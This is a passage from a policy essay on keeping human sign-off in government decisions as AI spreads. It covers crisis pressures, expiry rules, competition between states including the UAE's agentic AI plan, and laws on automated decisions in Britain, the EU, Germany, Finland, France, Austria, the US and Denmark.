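
Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, that keeping AI out of government decisions to avoid such trouble could backfire. Pressure to automate will probably keep growing, and an agency that has resisted it may give way suddenly in a crisis. It would then have little expertise, no tested tools and no time to test any. The systems available would be more autonomous than today's, and if fewer companies sold them, the agency would have less bargaining power.

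Vaintrob offers reasoning for this but little direct evidence. One plausible objection is that a conspicuous AI failure would make agencies more cautious, but the crisis need not involve AI. If hackers broke into an old government system, for example, ministers might demand a modern replacement within weeks. Another objection is that an agency that adopts AI early may come to depend on its supplier and be reluctant to regulate it. Vaintrob also concedes that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks or more eager to automate.

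The SBA's experience supports part of the argument. Its main contractor had done only limited work on disaster loans before the pandemic. The subcontractor that took over the applications started receiving them on 29 March 2020 and processing them eight days later. Its system did not reliably flag duplicates.

But SBA had also prepared for a surge. In 2018 it had asked bidders for software that could recommend decisions on a million applications in 60 days, or about 12 a minute. If an official took 15 minutes to review each case, keeping up would require about 180 officials on duty at all times. SBA could have planned for that workforce when it planned for the software. Adopting AI early makes a crisis safer only if the agency also works out how people will review cases at the new speed.

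Vaintrob recommends preparing teams of experts who can join the government at short notice, testing tools in advance, and keeping qualified staff who can take over if an automated system fails. She also warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when those safeguards are most needed. This is a good reason to design a four-hour version of a 24-hour review before a crisis.

### Emergencies at machine speed

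Some emergencies may not allow even four hours. Suppose word of a critical flaw in software that most government websites use leaks before the developers have finished a fix. Attackers with AI might exploit the flaw before officials could meet to discuss it. An agency could limit access to its sites in the meantime, but people could not then claim benefits or apply for permits online.

On the first day, nobody would know whether mass attacks were coming, and an official who assumed the worst could easily overestimate the harm from delay. If a week then passed without an attack, the agency still could not tell whether the fear had been exaggerated or the precautions had worked. An alarm like this would be a poor basis for giving software permanent authority to act alone.

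Limiting access to a website is also easy to reverse. A government could let software do it immediately, provided the restriction ends after six hours unless an official extends it. This arrangement works less well for actions that nobody can undo, including many that military rivals might feel pressure to automate.

### Expiry dates and mandatory reinstatement

An expiry date on an emergency rule can restore a suspended check if nobody acts, as the six-hour limit does for a blocked website. Parliament put a two-year limit on most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act, and they ended on schedule. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, with expiry dates on 16 provisions. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Legislators must vote again to keep an emergency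 rule past its expiry date, but they may do so.

Expiry dates in statutes would also have missed many of the changes SBA made to its procedures in 2020, because it made them through internal memos and emails. A better rule would cover any suspension of an approval step, whoever ordered it. For example, a suspension could end after 60 days unless the head of the agency publicly renewed it, with new estimates of the harm from delay and the losses that review would prevent. Under such a rule, DWP would have had to update its risk judgments several times in the first year.

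Somebody outside the agency's management should check those estimates, since managers who want speed can easily find figures that favour it. SBA's inspector general was well placed to do so. Ware (2023), who held the post, testified that before the first Paycheck Protection loan was paid, his office had issued two reports stressing the need for up-front controls. The warnings did not prevent the losses, perhaps because SBA was free to proceed without answering them. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if renewal required the inspector general's published opinion.

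Mandatory reinstatement goes further by requiring the agency to restart the check when a measurable condition is met. If DWP had been required to restore its Universal Credit controls once new claims fell below twice their normal number, it would have had to start in 2020. The agency should also have to review what it approved while the check was suspended, though this recovers only part of the loss. By March 2022, DWP had detected about 8 percent of the money it estimated it had overpaid in the previous 12 months.

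SBA recommends settling the legal framework before an emergency, so that staff can act quickly with all their controls in place. Two smaller relief programmes launched in 2021, for restaurants and entertainment venues, had such controls from the start, and SBA estimates that less than 1 percent of their funds went to fraud. But together they made only about 114,000 awards, and SBA already had a year's experience of the pandemic, so their results do not prove that it could have kept every check in the spring of 2020.

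A reinstatement law also depends on having people to carry it out. If software has taken over the ordinary work, the agency will need to keep trained reviewers employed or on call through years without an emergency, and give them enough real cases to stay in practice.

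## Competition between governments

A government that can afford reviewers and faces no emergency may still drop sign-off if a rival has dropped it and seems to be doing better. The argument's fourth premise rests on this pressure. If the premise is right, a country could lose careful review even if its voters want it and will pay for it.

### What governments compete for

Some firms and people can choose where to invest, live or register a business, and they may prefer the country that answers sooner. But they care about the total wait, and the time a reviewer spends reading a case is usually a small part of it. No company would move abroad to save the ten minutes of review in the earlier example, though it might well avoid a country with a nine-month queue. That country could clear the queue by abolishing review or by hiring more reviewers. Competition for firms therefore pushes governments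 to speed up review, and to abolish it only where reviewers are too expensive or too hard to find.

Governments also compete for military and economic security. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that states that rebuild their bureaucracies with AI will gain power over those that do not, and that defence will increasingly rely on governments that "can make better decisions faster". He expects AI to transform bureaucracy but not make it unnecessary, which leaves open whether officials would still approve individual decisions.

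Governments could probably keep human sign-off in much of the administration that supports a country's strength without falling far behind their rivals. If an official needs 40 hours to read the file for a power station that takes four years to build, skipping the reading saves one week out of 208, or about half a percent. The pressure to remove sign-off is much stronger when a decision loses its value within minutes, as a response to an attack might.

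Prestige is a third motive. A government can gain it by announcing a system before the system works, especially if it is the first to do so. Prestige can also lead to exports. McBride points to China's success in selling smart-city technology abroad and to the many developing countries that have adopted digital systems based on India's. A government that buys its administrative software from abroad may also adopt the supplier's assumptions about when a person must approve a decision.

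### A model with two governments

Suppose two governments each choose whether to keep or drop human sign-off. A single score measures how well each country does, accounting for speed, cost, errors and public trust. Each country scores 3 if both keep sign-off and 2 if both drop it. What they choose depends on the scores when only one drops it.

| Dropping alone pays | Keeping alone pays | Result |
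|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Both drop |
| 2.5 | 1 | Both keep or both drop |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Both keep |
| 4 | 2.5 | One keeps and the other drops |

With payoffs of 4 and 1, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping sign-off whatever the other does. If its rival keeps sign-off, a government gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If its rival drops sign-off, the government gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Both therefore drop it and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it.

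If dropping alone pays only 2.5 and keeping alone still pays 1, each government does best by copying the other, so either outcome is stable once both have reached it. Mistrust can then do the damage. If a government thinks its rival will keep sign-off with probability p, then

average payoff from keeping = 3p + 1(1 − p)

average payoff from dropping = 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

Keeping human sign-off is better for a government only if the probability that its rival will also keep it is greater than two thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure that its rival will keep sign-off would drop its own, even though neither government wants that result.

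If a government that keeps sign-off alone also gets 2.5, both governments keep it without needing to trust each other. If a government that drops sign-off alone gets 4 while the one that keeps it gets 2.5, one drops it, the other keeps it, and neither would gain by switching. Fast, careless governments could then coexist with slower, careful ones for a long time.

The game two governments are playing depends on whether faster decisions take something valuable from the rival. If only one government drops sign-off, it gets a payoff of 4 only if speed brings in enough firms, skilled workers or military strength to outweigh the extra errors. The government that keeps sign-off falls to 1 only if it loses those advantages. When the people affected cannot leave and the decision has no military use, the rival's choice hardly matters.

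Governments face this choice repeatedly, so both may keep human sign-off even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government keeps sign-off until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. The one that drops it first gains one point that year (4 instead of 3) and loses one point every year afterwards (2 instead of 3). It will keep sign-off if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. But this works only if each government can see whether the other has kept sign-off, and it is hard to tell from abroad when officials are approving decisions without reviewing them.

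The model assumes that both countries are better off with sign-off. That may be false for decisions that require little judgment, in which case neither country loses anything when both drop it. The model also treats each government as a single person, but a minister whose career depends on speed may gain from dropping sign-off even when the country loses.

### The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan

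The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a government competing to automate. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He said the Emirates would be the first government to use such systems widely, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. During those two years, the government will assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they carry out the change.

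In May the cabinet chose the first services to move, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and approved training for 80,000 federal employees. In every ministry and agency, a team headed by the minister or agency chief introduces the agents and sets targets for them, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government is therefore measuring the speed of the same people who decide how fast to go.

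Official descriptions have continued to emphasize autonomy. The Government of Dubai, in an account of a later progress briefing, describes models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". Inception42, a government-backed company installing agents across the federal government, says the agents will carry out complex tasks with limited human intervention, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*.

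It is hard to tell how much sign-off the target would remove. Half of all services could include many renewals and certificates that never left officials much to decide. A ministry under pressure to reach 50 percent would sensibly start with those, and might never need to include the more difficult services.

### Abu Dhabi's pilot with OpenAI

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on its own programme to become the world's first "AI-native" government, according to Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. Since October 2025, residents have been able to let a service called AutoGov renew licences, pay bills and book routine health appointments for them. Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official in the department behind it, wants people to no longer have to think about when their car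 registrations expire.

In a newer project on permits, Abu Dhabi and OpenAI are turning selected policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that a system can check an application against the rules and link its assessment to the relevant clause. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials make the final decisions, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). The links should make review easier, since an official can compare the assessment with the clause without searching for it, but they help less when the system has overlooked a clause.

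Abu Dhabi does not intend the framework to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. But it hopes that approvals that used to take days of manual review will take minutes, at any hour, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). Approving a shipment at night requires either an official on duty or a decision made without one. Abu Dhabi also plans to use the framework for construction permits, business licences and procurement. A refused construction permit can matter a great deal to the applicant, so whether an official must decide such cases will depend on how broadly Abu Dhabi interprets its limits on autonomous decisions.

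At least one of the officials in charge publicly defends human judgment. Al Hassan (2026) argues in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* that institutions have to maintain judgment and accountability if they want to preserve trust.

### The decree-law of December 2026

The UAE's federal government gave its plan a legal basis in December 2026. The new decree-law lets federal agencies use AI to exercise their powers and make decisions without a separate amendment to each statute, according to *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026). This removes a serious obstacle, because when every statute needs its own amendment, somebody has to defend each change. The automation of Dutch student grants, for example, needed its own Act.

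The same decree-law limits the use of AI in ways that seem surprising given the April announcement. AI may not replace an agency in exercising a discretionary power, though it may analyse the case and recommend an outcome. Using AI does not count as transferring or delegating the agency's powers, so the agency remains responsible. People keep their existing rights to object and appeal. When AI has played a substantial part in preparing a decision with legal effect on someone, the agency must tell that person, subject to secrecy and security requirements.

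Human oversight must be proportionate to the use, its risk and the system's autonomy. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that it can take different forms, unless existing legislation expressly forbids an automated decision. Reviewing only the exceptions, or auditing decisions afterwards, could therefore satisfy the law for low-risk decisions that involve no discretion. Each agency must assess and classify the risks itself, before and during use, while its chief is under pressure to move quickly. The cabinet has yet to issue the general rules that will define proportionate oversight.

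The ban on replacing discretion is the strongest protection in the decree-law, but an agency can get around it by having an official approve every recommendation without reading it. The government can also replace the discretion with detailed rules, as the Netherlands did for student grants and speeding fines, so that the ban has no discretionary power left to protect.

The decree-law also has gaps. According to Al Bayan, it leaves out tools that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions and cannot choose a course of action or carry it out. If an official always follows such a tool's suggestions, the applicant seems to have no right under this law to be told about it. The law applies to federal bodies, so it appears not to cover Abu Dhabi's own agencies.

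### How far the Emirates supports the premise

Prestige can drive automation, as it has in the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders repeatedly say they want to be first, and they have tied ministers' assessments to speed. This is a kind of rivalry, even though no other government forced them into it.

More evidence than that is needed for the fourth premise, that governments which keep review will suffer for it. Nobody has shown that a firm left another country because the Emirates decides faster, or that another government dropped sign-off in response. Delegations from Europe and South Asia visit Abu Dhabi, but according to Rashid they commonly ask how it got its departments to cooperate. They may be more interested in shared databases than in removing officials.

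Only one government can be first, so those that follow have less to gain from hurrying. Other countries would also find the Emirates hard to copy. Rashid cites a 2026 survey in which 86 percent of people there trusted their government to do the right thing, against 53 percent across 28 other countries. A government with less trust, or with a constitution that limits automated decisions, would face greater difficulties in moving as fast.

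The limits in the decree-law are the best evidence against the premise. A government that had publicly committed to autonomous decision-making, and had few domestic opponents able to stop it, still reserved discretionary decisions for its agencies. It may have feared errors and a loss of trust, which would mean that dropping sign-off is less beneficial than its announcements suggest. But the decree-law is new, and the AI agents have barely started work. The law's effect will become clearer once agencies have to choose between reading the ban carefully and meeting their 50 percent target.

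### Automated decisions under British and EU law

Competition has also affected the main European rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need such a law. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU.

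Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, give them human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. For many decisions, data protection law now permits step 6 of the six steps set out earlier, in which a person looks at the case only after somebody complains. Other limits, such as those the courts have placed on delegation, still apply.

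The Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or ethnicity. Software may make a significant decision by itself using such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. Many disability-benefit decisions would fall under this rule.

The Act's rules on automation do not apply to a decision if a person had "meaningful human involvement" in it. This test is close to the distinction between examined and nominal approval. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the ICO's draft guidance requires involvement to be active and not tokenistic. The ICO (2026) has found that organisations apply the test inconsistently. It consulted on the guidance until 29 May and expected to publish a final version in the summer, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). Ministers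 can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful in particular cases, so a later government could raise or lower the standard without a new Act.

The Act requires much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore falls outside this definition even if an officer has the opportunity and never uses it.

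The British government promoted the bill in 2024 as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years, though that figure covered many measures unrelated to automated decisions. The European Commission used a similar argument for its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected the package to save €5 billion by 2029. The package appeals to "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

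The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that the exception for contracts can apply even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

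Member states then dropped the changes to Article 22 from their first draft compromise (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council, which represents them, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree on a text.

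Governments loosen rules on automated decisions in the name of competitiveness, but they mainly intend to help private companies, which want cheaper compliance. A European agency could already automate its decisions if a statute authorised it, and none of these changes requires an agency to remove human sign-off. The British reform makes removing it easier for an agency that wants to do so for other reasons, such as saving money.

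### When rivalry raises standards

Strict rules can spread too. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to keep selling in its large, rich market. Other states adopted California's limits, and Congress later tightened the national ones. Companies that had already paid to comply had less reason to resist, and some gained an advantage over competitors that had not.

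The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a related argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Foreign firms follow EU rules to reach European consumers, who cannot easily move elsewhere, and they often apply the same rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more. Some governments then copy the rules into their own law, and many countries' privacy laws resemble the GDPR.

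This influence has affected British policy. British firms benefit from an EU "adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow from the EU to Britain without extra paperwork because the Commission considers British protection good enough. Fear of losing it stopped the government from pursuing a much wider overhaul of data protection, according to Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live*. The Commission scrutinised the narrower reform's rules on automated decisions but still renewed the adequacy decision in December 2025.

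Neither effect applies easily to sign-off. The EU can keep out a car or toy that breaks its rules, but not a building permit that an agency in another country issued without reading the file. Software suppliers could spread the requirement indirectly. A company that sells to European agencies has to provide a screen on which an official can refuse a draft, and it might include that screen in every version. But customers elsewhere could switch it off with almost no effort, and Bradford's theory predicts that a standard spreads poorly when firms can easily separate their markets.

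Competition over speed can also lead a government to hire more reviewers. In the 1970s and 1980s, critics complained of a "drug lag" because medicines often reached European patients before American ones. Congress responded in 1992 by charging drug companies fees, which the Food and Drug Administration used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to review deadlines. Approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade, and people still examined every application.

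The deadlines may have led some reviewers to hurry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. So a government that adds staff to match a rival's speed can still lose some care in its reviews, though far less than it would by abolishing review.

### Agencies without competitors

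Races to the bottom happen when the thing governments compete for can move. Rich countries have cut their corporate tax rates since the 1980s, partly because multinational companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country whose rules suit them. Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and a company can choose Delaware's corporate law without moving its staff or headquarters.

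For most administrative decisions, the person affected has only one agency to go to. A homeowner in England cannot ask Dubai for permission to build an extension, and an unemployed person in Nevada cannot claim benefits from a faster state next door. In the model, an agency with this kind of local monopoly loses almost nothing when a rival is faster, so both governments can keep human sign-off without trusting each other.

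The exceptions are work visas for skilled people, company registration, investment permits, medicines and a few similar services. Governments that compete hard on these could automate them without automating child protection or disability benefits. The Emirates' first group included services for businesses and investors, which fits this pattern, but also services for citizens.

Even when an agency has a monopoly, voters may compare it with agencies elsewhere and ask why their council takes eight weeks when another takes four. Economists call this yardstick competition. *Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1995) found signs of it in American elections, where voters judged a governor's tax rises against those in neighbouring states. Speed is easy to compare because agencies publish it. Wrong refusals are much harder to compare, so an agency could look better than its neighbour by having officials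 read less of each application. A government could correct some of this by publishing error rates from audits beside the processing times.

An agency with a monopoly can still face pressure from its own finance ministry. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch student-grant system all came from domestic decisions about money and workload, and reviewers were removed without any competition from foreign governments. Such competition may matter more over many decades, if states that automate grow stronger than those that do not.

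### An agreement between nuclear rivals

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to keep humans in control of the highest-stakes decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022.

The United States and China compete in almost everything to do with AI, so their agreement to keep human control over nuclear launches counts against the view that military rivals must automate whatever they can. But this agreement was unusually easy to reach. Neither country gains much from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and both could be destroyed if it did so by mistake. Dropping human control unilaterally is therefore a bad choice for either country, which puts them closer to the game in which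 both keep it. Launch decisions are also extremely rare, so keeping a person involved requires few reviewers.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Each country remains free to let AI analyse warnings, identify targets and draft options for the president. A president with a few minutes to respond would depend heavily on that work, and his or her approval could be almost a formality.

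The 2024 statement is still a political declaration without legal force, and it has no inspections, penalties or withdrawal procedure. Biden left office two months after making it, and his successors can change American policy without breaking a treaty. Neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because each would have to open its most secret procedures to a rival.

Governments could check an agreement about permits or benefits more easily, for example by letting outside auditors plant errors to see whether officials catch them. But they have less reason to negotiate one, since a careless planning decision in another country does them almost no harm. An agreement would be most useful for the few services where countries actually take firms and skilled workers from one another. Taxation is a partial precedent. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of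 15 percent, though the United States later obtained an exemption for its multinationals.

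## Laws that require a human decision

A statute can stop an agency from dropping human sign-off to save time or money, but the legislature can repeal it. Most such laws let software decide cases that involve no judgment and reserve the rest for officials, so the protection they give depends on what counts as judgment.

### Germany and Finland

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". The latter is an official's latitude in applying a vague term such as "suitable". Lawmakers reasoned that decisions involving either need a person to weigh the individual case. A fee set by a fixed table can meet these conditions, but however good the software was, the English house extension would not.

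Germany's government is preparing to amend the same Act in a way that could bypass the official without using software. Under a rule called deemed approval, an application would count as approved if the authority missed a deadline. A similar rule would treat an application as complete. The interior ministry has drafted wording and wanted a bill before the cabinet by the end of 2026, according to Bundesregierung (2026). Although no official would approve an application deemed approved, Section 35a would not apply because no machine would make the decision.

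In Finland, whether software may decide depends on the individual case. Under Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), an authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case assessment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could judge how serious an injury was and leave the software to calculate the payment. The software must follow rules that people have prepared in advance from the law. The decision must disclose that it was automated. Unless the system granted a request that affects nobody else, the person affected can demand a free review, which software may not decide.

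The Finnish limits are part of a law meant to encourage automation. The government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* states that the law's purpose was to make automated decisions possible and give them the legal basis that EU privacy law requires. Agencies have used it for modest tasks. In June 2026, the State Treasury decided to automate formulaic claims for compensation from the state, without any AI that learns (Valtiokonttori, 2026). It makes only about 1,600 compensation decisions a year, according to the Swedish text, Statskontoret's *Införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande vid skadeersättningar som grundar sig på statens skadeståndsansvar* (2026). At the ten minutes a case assumed earlier, reviewing all of them would take about 267 hours, or less than seven weeks of one official's full-time work. The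 Treasury therefore chose to automate without facing the overload described in the first premise.

Finland is considering whether to let AI make official decisions too. The current law covers only systems that follow predefined rules and in practice excludes any that act "more or less" autonomously, according to Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), the justice ministry's order for a study of possible changes. The government's programme promises to enable official decisions made with AI, but few authorities named a concrete need for it when an earlier project consulted them. The ministry also lists constitutional questions to settle first, including equality, legal protection and officials' liability for their acts. The study runs until the end of 2027. A bill that the Finnish government (2026) wants in force from January 2027 deals only with automated advice.

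### France's rule on self-learning algorithms

In 2018, the French parliament allowed administrations to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can strike down statutes. They argued that the administration would give up its power to assess each person's situation. The Council upheld the law that June, reasoning that the algorithm would apply only rules and criteria that the administration had set in advance.

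The Council relied on several safeguards. The administration must disclose that it used an algorithm, and must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. It may not rely on the algorithm alone if the person appeals, or let software decide using sensitive data. The Council concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation may not be the sole basis for a decision. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the duty to explain was meant to keep administrations from using algorithms they no longer control, such as deep learning.

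The French rule gives more room to automate discretionary decisions than the German one. An amendment in the Sénat, the upper house, would have restricted automation to the strict application of legal provisions to facts already established by other means, but the final law left this restriction out. A ministry that publishes a scoring scheme for a discretionary grant may therefore let software award it.

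The ruling is hard to apply to language models. A model usually does not change after an agency installs it, so it does not revise its own rules. But the agency did not set those rules in advance, and nobody can yet explain in detail how a model reached a particular refusal. A plausible explanation written by the model afterwards would not satisfy a court that took the ruling seriously.

### Austria abolishes a sign-off requirement

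Until autumn 2026, Austrian law required a person to approve every written administrative decision, even when a machine produced thousands of them. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the lower house voted on 23 September to let authorities issue decisions without that approval, using fixed rules or AI. The upper house agreed on 8 October, according to *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026).

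The Austrian government's bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden*, lets ministers or the authorities themselves choose by regulation which matters to automate. A matter must be suitable for automation given its facts, its legal questions and the state of the technology. The authority must test the system first, monitor it, and keep a "determining influence" over it, including the ability to intervene. Anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks. The objection cancels the decision, and a person must make a new one.

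This is the last of the six steps, but with a much stronger appeal than usual, because the person does not have to prove a mistake. An earlier draft went further and would have let people refuse automation at the start of a case, according to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*). The bill the government later introduced does not include that option.

The same notes say that discretion does not in itself prevent automation. They cite legal scholars who argue that software can exercise discretion if the administration has fixed in advance how that discretion is to be used, for example in a decree. The head of an authority can approve an ordinary rule-based program once, because its programming already determines every result. According to the notes, this reasoning does not easily apply to machine learning.

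The four laws would treat the same decisions differently:

| Decision without an official | Germany | Finland | France | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from a fixed table | Yes, if a legal provision permits it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a regulation lists it |
| Discretionary grant, scored on criteria fixed in advance | No | Only once an official has assessed whatever needs judgment | Yes, without sensitive data | Possibly |
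| The same grant, judged by a language model | No | No | Probably not | Possibly |

Austria's parliament could abolish the country's old requirement of human approval by a simple majority because only an ordinary statute imposed it. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1987 that the constitution required only that the authority really control the process. It did not require a signature on a decision, or even that a particular person make it.

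### Reasoned decisions in US courts

American law has no general requirement that a person make each administrative decision. Courts strike down an agency's rule if the agency failed to consider the relevant matter or give adequate reasons. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that this standard already requires people to do substantial work on a rule drafted by AI.

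They compare language models to the mathematical models that agencies have long used. An agency that bases a rule on a mathematical model must explain its assumptions and defend its method if somebody challenges it. By the same logic, an agency would have to explain how it chose a language model, what prompts it used, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. A federal appeals court described the requirement that the agency, rather than its computer, answer for the policy it chooses as a safety valve.

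The agency must also consider significant public comments. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed using AI to rescind half of all federal regulations, with 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment, or under 17 minutes for 100,000 comments. Ascher and Lewis think a court could find that an agency working this way had not deliberated at all. They call their analysis provisional and doubt that agencies will go that far. When they wrote, the expected surge in AI-written rescissions had not happened.

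American courts are much better at testing reasons than at finding out whether anyone read the file. In 1941, the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record before deciding. A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Albathani v. INS* (2003), which involved the immigration appeals board's practice of affirming decisions without opinion. The court noted that the board member who rejected a migrant's appeal had decided more than 50 cases that day, about one every ten minutes, but it declined to conclude that the member had not reviewed the case.

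A language model makes this gap more serious because it can write a page of reasons that the official never considered. If those reasons hold up in court, they could protect an approval that was only nominal. Litigation is also expensive, so while industry groups and states regularly sue over major regulations, someone who loses a small benefit seldom reaches a federal judge.

Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) proposes a stricter practice than courts are likely to enforce. Agencies would deliberately limit AI-generated text to the amount their staff could properly review, and would not use a model for tasks where checking its work took as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one precedent, but cannot easily check whether it fits all of them.

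### A doctor's decision on medical claims

Some statutes name the profession of the person who must decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and effective from January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change the treatment on those grounds. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

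The Act therefore requires examined approval, at least on paper. Doctors who rejected claims in batches, as ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors did, would not meet this standard. The Act still lets insurers approve claims by machine, so it slows only the decisions that can hurt the patient. This makes it cheaper to obey than a rule covering every claim. If an insurer refuses one claim in ten, doctors need to read only a tenth of the files.

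A licensed professional has some independence that an ordinary reviewer lacks, because a doctor who signs carelessly can lose their licence as well as their job. But the insurer still pays the doctor and sets the workload. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, faces a similar problem in a trial that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must confirm each refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money their reviews save.

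Federal politicians have tried to override state laws on AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. The proposal was supposed to exempt rules about state governments' own use of AI, so laws requiring sign-off from a state's own officials were less at risk than laws regulating companies.

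California's rule may also be hard to displace because it does not depend on AI. States regulated insurance and the medical profession long before insurers had language models. If a court struck down the rule's provisions on algorithms, the legislature could still require a doctor to make every denial, whatever tools the insurer used.

### How a rule can weaken without repeal

Denmark has shown how to rewrite laws so that fewer decisions need judgment. In January 2018, all the parties in its parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since that July ministries have had to assess each bill for this. Under the principles, rules should be simple and clear, agencies should share definitions, and automated case processing should be possible. A bill might replace "reasonable travel costs" with a fixed rate per kilometre. An official would then have nothing to decide,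 and the decision would become eligible for full automation under a test like Germany's, without any change to the test.

Clear rules make decisions more predictable and less arbitrary, but they can fail people in unusual situations, such as a disabled traveller who needs a taxi. Danish ministries may keep discretion where a matter needs it, but they have to write the law before they know which unusual cases will come up. Under Germany's current modernisation programme, new laws should also permit automation, so section 35a could protect fewer decisions over time. Austria's method is quicker still, because an authority can set out in a decree how it will use its discretion, without asking parliament to change the statute.

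An agency can also satisfy a rule requiring a human decision by having an official glance at the file. Finland's patent and registration office, PRH, uses software to draft some decisions that an officer then handles, and it does not class these as automated decisions. That is a fair reading of the law, and the officer may examine each draft closely. But the decisions would stay in the same legal category if the officer approved every draft unread, and applicants would not get the notice and other safeguards that apply to automated decisions. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, proposed in 2014 that human intervention should have to be real and not just formal, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. French law still sets no minimum review time or refusal rate for telling real intervention from formal approval.

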